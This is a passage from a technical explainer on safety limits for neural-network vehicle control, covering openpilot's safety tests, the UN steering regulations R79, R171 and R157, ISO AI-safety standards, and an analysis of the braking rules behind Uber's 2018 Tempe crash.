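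Two more checks measure the quality of the tests. The first requires 100% line coverage, meaning the unit tests must run every line of the safety code. This doesn't prove that each line is correct. If a developer typed a torque limit of 15,000 instead of 1,500, a test that requested 100 units would run that line and still pass.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would catch mistakes in the code. A tool makes small deliberate errors, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests on each altered version. If they all pass, the tests have a gap. comma's tool used to take 45 minutes, which is too long to run after every change. For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the company wrote a replacement that takes 30 seconds. It also shortened the safety tests by 31% by trying only values close to each limit. This makes sense for a simple comparison, where mistakes are likely to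 be at the boundary, but it could miss an error that appears only with very large numbers.

None of these methods checks whether the limit itself is right, so code with an unsuitable limit passes every check if its test uses the same value.

Fleet records from 2022 showed that errors in the logic can also persist for a long time. Over 21,832 hours of engaged driving, openpilot shut off immediately 195 times, or once every 112 hours on average. In 152 of those cases, the main computer and the panda had conflicting records of whether openpilot was engaged. comma traced most of a recent increase to its safety code for Nissans, which had always contained the bug. When the panda blocked a message, it also set `controls_allowed` to false, so one rejected command ended the whole session. By comma's definition, this error was on the safe side because the panda did too little rather than too much,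 but a driver in the middle of a bend would still have had to take over the steering without warning.

### What the network gained when comma removed MPC

While comma was tightening the tests of its limiter, it was also removing conventional software between the network and the panda. In earlier versions, the network predicted the path a human driver would take. The prediction could start from a slightly different position or speed than the car's, so a model predictive controller calculated a feasible way to reach the predicted path. The controller penalised jerk to keep the motion smooth, but engineers had to tune it carefully so that it was neither sluggish nor aggressive.

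In early 2024, the network began to output curvature directly, and comma removed model predictive control (MPC) from the car's steering software. comma still used MPC during training to calculate the correct steering for the network to learn. *openpilot 0.10* replaced MPC in training with a world model, a network that predicts future images and motion. The same release removed MPC from speed control in Experimental mode, which *openpilot 0.9.0* had introduced in 2022. In this mode, the car drives at the speed the network expects a human to drive, slows for bends and stops at traffic lights.

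On the five-level scale in the first section, the network moved from choosing a path to choosing a curvature and, in Experimental mode, an acceleration. It still does not control the car directly. Ordinary software converts the curvature into a torque or an angle for the particular car, and the panda and the steering unit still apply their limits. The change removed MPC, a stage that could turn an abrupt or inconsistent path into a smooth one. MPC did not protect against a smooth path into the wrong lane, because it would have followed that path accurately. Under comma's classification, MPC was never a safety measure, because it ran on the main computer.

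In the standard Chill mode, a conventional rule still sets the distance to the car in front, but it can brake only for a vehicle that the network has detected. Before version 0.10, comma's training filter discarded 78% of low-speed frames. The company reduced this to 52% to improve detection of stopped cars, and tested the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stationary vehicle.

comma plans to move the network's speed control into Chill mode for version 1.0. Drivers who test its development versions already use Experimental mode more than the conventional alternative, according to *openpilot 0.11*. As that share grows, the panda's acceleration and braking limits become the main restriction on what the network can do with the car's speed.

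### Does safety depend on the network?

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". The post replied to users who asked which parts they could modify. It said they could change the network, the controls, the tuning and even the sensors, as long as they left the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

Functional safety here means only protection against malfunctioning electronics, such as a steering command that is suddenly far too large. In that sense the claim largely holds. The panda applies the same limits to commands from a good network, a bad one or a random number generator, and pressing the brake pedal disengages any of them.

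A network can still cause a crash without exceeding a limit. If it wrongly steers with a lateral acceleration of only 0.5 m/s², the example car crosses its lane line in about 1.8 seconds. The panda doesn't block the command, because the same command would be normal in a gentle bend. The car stays in its lane only if the driver notices and corrects the steering.

The braking limit also means that the driver must handle hard stops. At 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 129 m to stop. At 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, it needs 56 m. If the network detects a stationary car 100 m ahead and immediately brakes as hard as the panda permits, its own car will still hit the stationary one at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). A driver can avoid the collision by braking at 8 m/s², but has to begin within about 1.5 seconds if the car has not already slowed. The limit exists because sudden, unnecessary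 hard braking is also dangerous, especially with another car close behind. *opendbc* lists automatic emergency braking among its longer-term goals.

The *Safety* page acknowledges that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient". To keep drivers alert, openpilot watches them with a second camera and warns them when they look away. Another neural network judges their attention and runs on the main computer, which comma had described as having no safety function. In 2022 the company found a 60% discrepancy between the number of distraction alerts on the road and the number its tests had predicted. The tests ran on PCs, while the network in the car ran on a less precise 8-bit processor, and the resulting errors had gone unnoticed.

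Around the same time, comma began adjusting driver monitoring according to the car's speed and the driving network's estimate of whether the car should brake. This made the alerts feel fairer to drivers. But if the network failed to recognise a hazard, that could also affect how soon openpilot warned a driver who was looking away from it.

The rules for modified versions now cover more than the panda. According to the *Safety* page, developers must not weaken the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. Those who change the safety code may not use the openpilot name, and their version must still pass the full set of safety tests. comma bans developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers, but the modified software can still drive a car.

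## UN steering rules and the standards for AI in safety functions

comma chose openpilot's limits itself. A carmaker selling in Europe, Japan or another country that applies the UN's vehicle regulations has less freedom, because a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the regulations, and three of them concern automated steering. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment in general. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems that steer and control speed together, under the name driver control assistance systems (DCAS). Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, during which the person at the wheel need not watch the road.

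### Which functions Regulation 79 allows

Regulation 79 sorts automatically commanded steering functions by how much the system decides.

| Category | Function |
|---|---|
| A | Low-speed manoeuvring, such as parking, at up to 10 km/h |
| B1 | Keeping the car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel |
| B2 | Keeping the car in its lane for long periods without further driver commands |
| C | A single lane change on the driver's command |
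| D | A single manoeuvre that the system proposes and the driver confirms |
| E | A series of manoeuvres that the system chooses and carries out by itself |

A November 2018 amendment to UN Regulation 79 left steering categories B2, D and E outside the regulation "until specific provisions are introduced" (UNECE, 2018). A car that decided for itself when to overtake therefore could not be approved under the regulation, whether a neural network or hand-written rules made the decision. The amendment also defined an emergency steering function, which steers briefly to avoid a collision.

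For lane keeping in cars and vans, Regulation 79 limits lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² and lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, to 5 m/s³. The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 N of force. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the same three limits, with a lower lateral acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier goods vehicles.

Unlike the command limits in Autoware or openpilot, the acceleration figure is partly a performance requirement. The manufacturer declares a lateral acceleration, at most 3 m/s², up to which the system must keep the car in its lane. A system too weak to hold the lane in a bend at the declared value would fail.

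### What the half-second average permits

The average jerk over half a second is the change in lateral acceleration during that time, divided by 0.5 s. If *a*(*t*) is the lateral acceleration at time *t*, the rule requires

[*a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − 0.5 s)] / 0.5 s ≤ 5 m/s³

so the lateral acceleration may rise by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half second. Within the half second, it may rise as suddenly as the hardware allows. For the example car at 30 m/s, 2.5 m/s² corresponds to about 7 degrees at the steering wheel, which a by-wire motor turning at 500 degrees per second covers in 14 milliseconds.

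Suppose a faulty network uses the whole allowance by commanding 2.5 m/s² at once, holding it for half a second, then going to 3 m/s². On the idealised geometry, the car moves 0.31 m sideways in the first half second and another 1.0 m in the next, crossing its lane line after about 0.8 seconds. If jerk were held to 5 m/s³ at every instant, the car would move 0.8 m in the first second and cross the line slightly after that second ended. The difference would be smaller on the road because a real car takes time to respond, but a manufacturer that enforces 5 m/s³ continuously is still stricter than the rule.

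The average probably exists for practical reasons. Testers calculate jerk from measured acceleration, and the calculation magnifies every vibration and bump.

### Bends and lane changes

A limit on lateral acceleration can also cause a car to leave its lane. At 30 m/s, a bend with a 200 m radius requires a lateral acceleration of 4.5 m/s². If the example car enters the bend at that speed but is limited to 3 m/s², it crosses the outer lane line in a little over a second. To take the bend within the limit, it must slow to 24.5 m/s (88 km/h) before entering.

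GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), an entry in an online library of vehicle regulations, records a British proposal to let lane-keeping systems exceed the limit when a car could not otherwise stay in its lane, for example on a tightening curve. A later document superseded the proposal. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another amendment from 2020 dealt with measurement problems by adding tolerances and specifying where on the car testers measure lateral acceleration.

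Regulation 171 requires that the system can adjust its speed to the curvature of the road. It also lets cars and vans exceed 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration on four conditions. The system must show the driver the situation that may call for harder cornering, no warning about the driver's attention may be active, the car must remain predictable and controllable, and the car must not exceed the speed limit that the system has determined. The regulation sets no higher limit, so above 3 m/s² the only bound is what the manufacturer can justify to the authority.

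During a lane change, the steering system must be designed to avoid adding more than 1.5 m/s² to the lateral acceleration caused by the bend, or exceeding 3.5 m/s² in total. Regulation 79 originally limited the added acceleration to 1 m/s². If the car accelerates sideways for half the distance and slows for the rest, moving across one 3.5 m lane takes at least 3.1 seconds at 1.5 m/s² and 3.7 seconds at 1 m/s².

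The lane-change rules also cover traffic behind the car, which no limit on the steering command could do. A vehicle approaching in the target lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind. If the car's speed is *v* and the approaching vehicle's is *u*, the gap must be at least

*v* × 1 s + (*u* − *v*) × *A* + (*u* − *v*)² / (2 × 3 m/s²)

where *A* is the time before the other driver is assumed to brake. It is 0.4 seconds if the system detected the approaching vehicle's full width for at least a second while moving towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. For a car at 100 km/h and an approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the gap is 43 m or 51 m.

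If the sensors detect nothing, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. In this example, a car whose sensors reach only 40 m behind it may not change lanes. A learned planner must therefore have learned this rule reliably, or a separate program must check its proposed lane changes against the rule.

### How quickly the driver has to react

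The maximum override force of 50 N produces a torque of 9.5 Nm on a steering wheel 38 cm across, about three times what comma's 2018 rules allowed. A driver who brakes harder than the system also overrides its speed control. Under the original version of Regulation 171, the system may then resume speed control only after a separate action by the driver.

The regulation requires every action of the system, including a failure, to remain controllable given the driver's reaction time. The original version gives no figure for that time. The 01 series of amendments, which took effect in 2025, allows some systems to operate without prompting drivers to hold the wheel. For these systems, the manufacturer may not assume a reaction time below one second unless it can demonstrate that other measures keep the car controllable.

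In the calculation above, the wrong command moves the car 1.3 m sideways in one second, taking it across the lane line. Meeting the limits on acceleration and jerk therefore does not by itself show that a driver can control the car. Regulation 171 lists further measures a manufacturer can use, such as a tighter limit on steering output, a different position in the lane or driver monitoring.

A driver who looks away gets a warning after at most five seconds and a more intense one within another three. If that has no effect, the system must begin to stop the car within another ten seconds. A car at 130 km/h could travel 650 m in those 18 seconds with nobody watching the road.

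Regulation 171 requires deceleration to remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, unless safety requires harder braking. It sets no numerical limit for normal driving. The car must also have an automatic emergency braking system, and the driver-assistance system may not switch it off or suppress its braking. This provides a backup if a network fails to brake for a stationary car, though both systems may use the same camera.

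### When the system starts the manoeuvre

The original Regulation 171 marked its requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres only as "Reserved". The 01 series, which became binding on 26 September 2025, added them (United Nations, 2025). It allows a system to start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself, but only on a highway and only while the system still requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The driver must have time to reject the manoeuvre, and the system may not start one within seven seconds of warning the driver to look at the road.

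The next amendments, the 02 series, extend these permissions to other roads and to hands-off driving. UN delegates adopted them in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The 01 series became binding six months after the UN notified governments, so on the same timetable the 02 series would not become binding before the end of 2026.

The European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC's) *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes the rules as allowing hands-off driving on motorways and system-initiated manoeuvres with hands on the wheel everywhere else, including in cities. ETSC objects that drivers can look at the road while thinking about something else, which driver monitoring cannot directly detect, as stated in Regulation 171. ETSC also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes, because Europe has no central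 body that collects crash reports as NHTSA does in the United States.

Governments raised related doubts in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Norway's representative said that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each new version adds uses and does not correct safety defects in the previous one. The chair of the parent committee said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Neither chair is recorded as citing results from cars on the road.

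### A car that nobody supervises

*UN Regulation No 157* (UNECE, 2021) states that the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle". The first version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised this to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over and normally allows at least ten seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop.

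Until the driver takes over, the system must also handle emergencies. If a collision is imminent, it must brake, as hard as the car can if necessary, and it may swerve within its lane. Under Regulation 157, any braking demand above 5 m/s² is an emergency manoeuvre.

In a supervised car, a low limit on the system's steering gives the driver time to correct a mistake, and the driver can still swerve harder than the system. Without a supervisor, the same limit can prevent the only swerve that would avoid a collision. Suppose the car has to move 0.8 m sideways within its lane to miss an object on the road. At 30 m/s, the car travels 22 m while doing this at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², but 14 m at 7 m/s², ignoring the time the steering needs to respond. An object that comes into view 18 m ahead is avoidable only with the harder swerve.

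The limit also offers less protection from the network's errors when there is no driver to notice them. Even a gentle wrong command, like the 0.5 m/s² in the openpilot example, then takes the car out of its lane. An unsupervised car therefore needs to be allowed harder manoeuvres, with a check on whether each one is right.

The assumption about traffic behind the car has the same weakness. If a Level 2 car at 130 km/h detects nothing behind it, Regulation 171 lets the system assume that any undetected vehicle is doing at most 130 km/h, for which the formula gives a gap of 36 m. A car approaching at 200 km/h on an unrestricted motorway would need 107 m, though an attentive driver in the Level 2 car might see it in the mirror. For automated lane keeping, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records an amendment that allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can assess how fast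 other vehicles are approaching and cope with that speed.

A separate UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service. China has issued a mandatory national standard that applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if a Level 4 car can no longer continue its trip, the standard requires it to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is.

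### Steering standards that assume a driver

ISO 19725, the steer-by-wire guideline for manual driving, appeared in May 2026. It assumes that the driver is holding the steering wheel and does not cover drivers who misuse a system by letting go.

The published extract on iTeh lists five safety goals. While the car is moving, the system must prevent self-steering, a loss of steering, a loss of feedback torque to the driver, a blocked steering wheel, and a mismatch between the steering wheel and the road wheels. After a fault, the car may have to slow down or operate under a speed limit. The standard also includes tests of whether the driver can still control the car after a fault.

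Some of ISO 19725 would still matter if a neural network steered the car, particularly the goals for self-steering and loss of steering. Feedback torque matters only to a person holding the wheel. The standard also defines steerability as the ability to convert the driver's steering-wheel angle into movement of the road wheels. In a hands-free car, software sends the steering request, and the standard does not cover whether that request is sensible or what happens if it stops arriving.

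NHTSA's functional-safety study of automated lane centring examines the system that sends such requests. Its safety goals are to prevent hazards such as steering too little or too much to stay in the lane, losing lane centring unexpectedly, and transferring control badly between system and driver.

The ISO 26262 grade for a steering hazard depends heavily on who is supervising. An unintended lane departure in heavy motorway traffic can get the worst scores for severity and exposure, as self-steering did in the power-steering study by Becker and colleagues. The grade is then ASIL C if most drivers could correct the departure and ASIL D if nobody is there to correct it, even though the fault and the hardware are the same.

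### A conventional function that supervises the network

ISO 26262 was written for software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. A reviewer can trace a line of code to a requirement, but cannot do the same with one of the millions of numbers in a neural network. Two documents published in 2024 address this problem.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, applies to all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, which are available, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III.

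One architecture in TR 5469 adds a supervision function, simpler and more conventional than the AI system, to keep the AI's behaviour within safe limits. The supervisor checks each action the AI proposes against fixed constraints and, if the action breaks them, overrides it or switches to a backup. If the supervisor can prevent every dangerous outcome by itself, engineers can apply the strict safety methods to the supervisor, and the network mainly affects how well the car drives.

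comma's panda follows much the same pattern and has the same weakness, since it cannot recognise a smooth path into the wrong lane. A supervisor that could do so would have to know where the lanes are, and that information may come from another neural network. Then the supervisor is no longer a purely conventional function, and the same problem of evidence returns one stage earlier.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, is specific to road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It covers ordinary software and hardware errors as well as AI components whose outputs are inadequate even though nothing has broken. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its training and test data, and build an assurance argument, a structured case that the evidence supports the claim of safety. It does not prescribe a kind of network or the architecture around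 it.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC intend a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed it and set requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, replace or withdraw.

### Testing software that can change its answer

A UN committee document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists planning and motion control among the uses of AI in vehicle safety systems. It excludes learning during operation in regulated systems and treats a retrained network as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have assessed again before sending it to cars. A product that learned as Wayve's Twizy did, updating its network between drives based on the driver's takeovers, would not fit this approach.

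In 2026, UN delegates also proposed changes to how authorities test systems under Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs lists a new paragraph on "non-repeatable outcomes", and the summary there of a related proposal mentions the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms. Two approaches to the same test dummy never produce identical camera images, so a neural network may brake on one approach but not the other.

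A few physical tests provide little evidence of how reliable such a system is. If a network fails one approach in ten at random, it passes a single test 90% of the time and three in a row 73% of the time. It takes 29 consecutive passes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten, and a rate just under that would still be far too high for emergency braking.

### Does any of these texts forbid direct control?

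None of these rules forbids a neural network from sending raw commands to the steering, brakes or throttle. The introduction to Regulation 171 describes its provisions as technologically neutral, and the application for approval must even explain how the system connects to other vehicle systems or "directly controls output variables". The regulation's limits on acceleration and jerk apply to the car's motion, and it does not specify which component must enforce them. In principle, a manufacturer could try to persuade an authority that the network itself always stays within those limits.

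Such a manufacturer would need strong evidence, since Regulation 171 also requires failures to remain controllable. An external command limit makes that evidence much easier to provide, because engineers can test a few inequalities far more thoroughly than a network. The mandatory emergency braking system can add braking that the network failed to request, but it can't replace the command limit because it doesn't check the network's steering.

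The wording of Regulation 171 shows which requirements are firm. A provision with "shall" must always hold in the relevant tests. "Shall aim to" means the system is generally expected to comply but may not manage it in all circumstances. "Shall be designed to" applies where an authority can assess the design more easily than the performance. The half-second jerk limit uses "shall", whereas the system "shall aim to" avoid a collision or reduce its severity when it detects a risk of one. An authority can therefore reject a car for steering too abruptly based on one measurement, but it has to judge the system as a whole when assessing a wrong decision in traffic.

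In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards instead of going through this approval procedure, and regulators can order recalls afterwards. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was accelerating work on federal performance standards. These were still plans at that point, and no federal standard limited the lateral acceleration or jerk that a driver-assistance system could command.

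## The Uber crash in Tempe: limits that withheld braking

Limits meant to prevent needless hard braking can be fatal when the hazard is real. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software did not slow the car for her.

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added sensors, computers and its own driving software. Unlike NVIDIA's and Wayve's end-to-end learned controllers, Uber's software combined learned perception with separate stages that predicted how objects would move, planned the car's motion and limited its braking. The case matters here because those limits withheld braking after perception had failed. Uber was aiming for Level 4 on mapped routes, but a human operator had to supervise during tests.

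### From detection to impact

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings. The car was in the right-hand lane, at about the speed limit of 45 mph (20 m/s), and the woman was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
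|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 m/s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
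| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

To predict a path, the software combined an object's recent positions with a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing, because she was not near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the measured movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

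At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner plotted a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

Uber could have expected people to cross the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people doing so.

### The one-second wait

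Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. The software then followed three rules:

1. For one second, it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during this time but received no alert.
2. If the hazard remained after one second and braking within the two caps could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
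3. If braking within the caps could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the speed of the impact.

Because of the one-second wait, the third rule would probably apply in any real emergency. An emergency by definition already required more than the caps allowed, and after the wait the car was closer to the hazard. Braking within the caps would then be enough only if the hazard had moved away or the software had misjudged it.

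In Tempe, the wait before braking ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the recordings do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17.4 m/s). It had slowed slightly only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking, so they are weak evidence that the caps were needed.

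The risk of false alarms could justify a short check, but it is a poor reason for the third rule, which applied only after the software had spent a second checking the hazard and still predicted a collision.

### How much speed each limit cost

When deceleration rises from zero at a constant jerk *j*, the speed removed after time *t* is

Δ*v* = ½ × *j* × *t*²

Braking for 1.2 seconds with jerk capped at 5 m/s³ would reduce speed by at most ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s. Deceleration would reach only 6 m/s² in that time, so the 7 m/s² ceiling would have no effect.

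After the crash, Uber raised the jerk cap to 20 m/s³. The NTSB gives no new deceleration ceiling. If it stayed at 7 m/s², the car would reach that ceiling in 0.35 seconds, losing 1.2 m/s, and would lose another 6.0 m/s in the remaining 0.85 seconds, for a total of about 7.2 m/s.

The one-second wait left only 0.2 seconds for braking.

| Rule | Speed removed before impact |
|---|---|
| One-second wait, jerk cap of 5 m/s³ | 0.1 m/s |
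| One-second wait, jerk cap of 20 m/s³ | 0.4 m/s |
| No wait, jerk cap of 5 m/s³ | 3.6 m/s |
| No wait, jerk cap of 20 m/s³, ceiling of 7 m/s² | 7.2 m/s |

The first two rows assume that the car brakes after the wait, but the third rule prevented that braking. Even under that assumption, raising the jerk cap would have achieved almost nothing unless the wait was also removed.

The table understates the benefit of hard braking, because a car that slows down also takes longer to reach the point of impact. The Volvo covered about 22 m in its last 1.2 seconds. With the settings in the last row, it would have braked for nearly 1.5 seconds over that distance and slowed to about 10 m/s. Its kinetic energy would then have been little more than a third of what it was in the actual impact.

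The car could brake even harder. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road, which would stop it from 19.3 m/s in 21 m. Almost exactly that distance remained, but brakes need a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so a low-speed impact was still likely.

A correct prediction slightly earlier would have made hard braking unnecessary. Within Uber's original caps, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 m. The car was still more than 45 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that what it had classified as a bicycle would stay in the next lane. The caps therefore allowed enough braking only if the software predicted the hazard early enough.

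### The emergency braking that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both tried to brake.

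Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s).

Volvo's system began to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system was allowed to do next.

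The manufacturer ran these simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the Tempe speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 60 km/h (37 mph).

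### The operator

With Volvo's system off, only the operator could brake hard enough. openpilot also leaves hard braking to the driver, but Uber's software didn't apply even the braking that its own limits allowed.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show about six seconds before impact, and looked up again with about one second left. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

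The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Research on automation finds that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A test car that drives well most of the time therefore makes its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both people's jobs to one operator, who also had to record events on a tablet. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

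### What the Board concluded and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

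NTSB criticised the braking limits in separate findings, though they are not in its statement of probable cause. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining this suppression with a lack of braking when a crash was unavoidable, and to switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its functions.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different rules.

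| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Jerk cap | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| If braking could not prevent a collision | Alert and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking to reduce the impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Earlier positions of a reclassified object | Discarded | Kept |
| People in the car | One | Two, with a camera system that detects inattention |
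| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. The conflicts that had kept emergency braking off could therefore be solved within nine months. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, notes that Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

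Uber then ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is limited evidence, because Uber's engineers knew which failure they had to fix. Uber also reported that removing the wait had not increased hard braking for false alarms. But its cars were then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this result was untested at 45 mph.

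### Injuries from braking too hard

Uber had reason to worry about harsh braking. In 2026, the news site TechCrunch examined injury reports that employers had filed with OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, about people who supervise test cars for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Zoox's drivers reported that the problem continued in July 2026.

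Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. A driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason. Some of Zoox's cars braked for debris that did not exist. Others stopped abruptly as a fallback when the driving system shut down after an internal fault.

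An injury does not prove that the braking was wrong. Another Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path, according to SlashGear. The records are incomplete because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Both companies replied that their test fleets drive millions of miles, and Waymo put its figure in the tens of millions. Nobody can calculate the risk of a single unnecessary stop without knowing how many false alarms occurred and how hard the car braked in each.

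Other evidence suggests that a cautious fleet can still be safe overall. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that the mistakes Waymo's cars made were almost always from too much caution, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, though this figure does not isolate the effect of the cars' braking policy.

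A simple calculation shows how the two risks compare. Let *p* be the probability that a detected hazard is real, *B* the harm that hard braking prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that hard braking causes if it is not. Braking reduces the expected harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If hitting a pedestrian at speed is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary hard stop, the car should brake whenever the hazard has more than about a 1% chance of being real. That ratio is illustrative, and *C* is larger on a fast road with a lorry close behind. Uber's third rule in effect set *B* to zero whenever the car could not avoid the collision completely, as if an impact at 10 m/s were no better than one at 17 m/s.

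The injury reports are a reason to be careful about raising the caps on deceleration and jerk, but they do not justify a one-second delay in braking. Uber's software could have started to brake within its original caps while it checked the hazard, which would have slowed the car by 2.5 m/s over the full second. If the software had recognised a false alarm after 0.3 seconds and released the brakes, the car would have lost only about 0.2 m/s, with a peak deceleration of 1.5 m/s², roughly what a driver uses to slow for a red light.

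## Mobileye: learned decisions inside hand-written safety rules

Uber's limits applied when a collision was close. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has published rules meant to keep a car out of such situations. Its neural networks learn much of the driving, but its engineers write the rules on distance and right of way by hand and keep them outside the networks.

### Learned desires and a planner that does not learn

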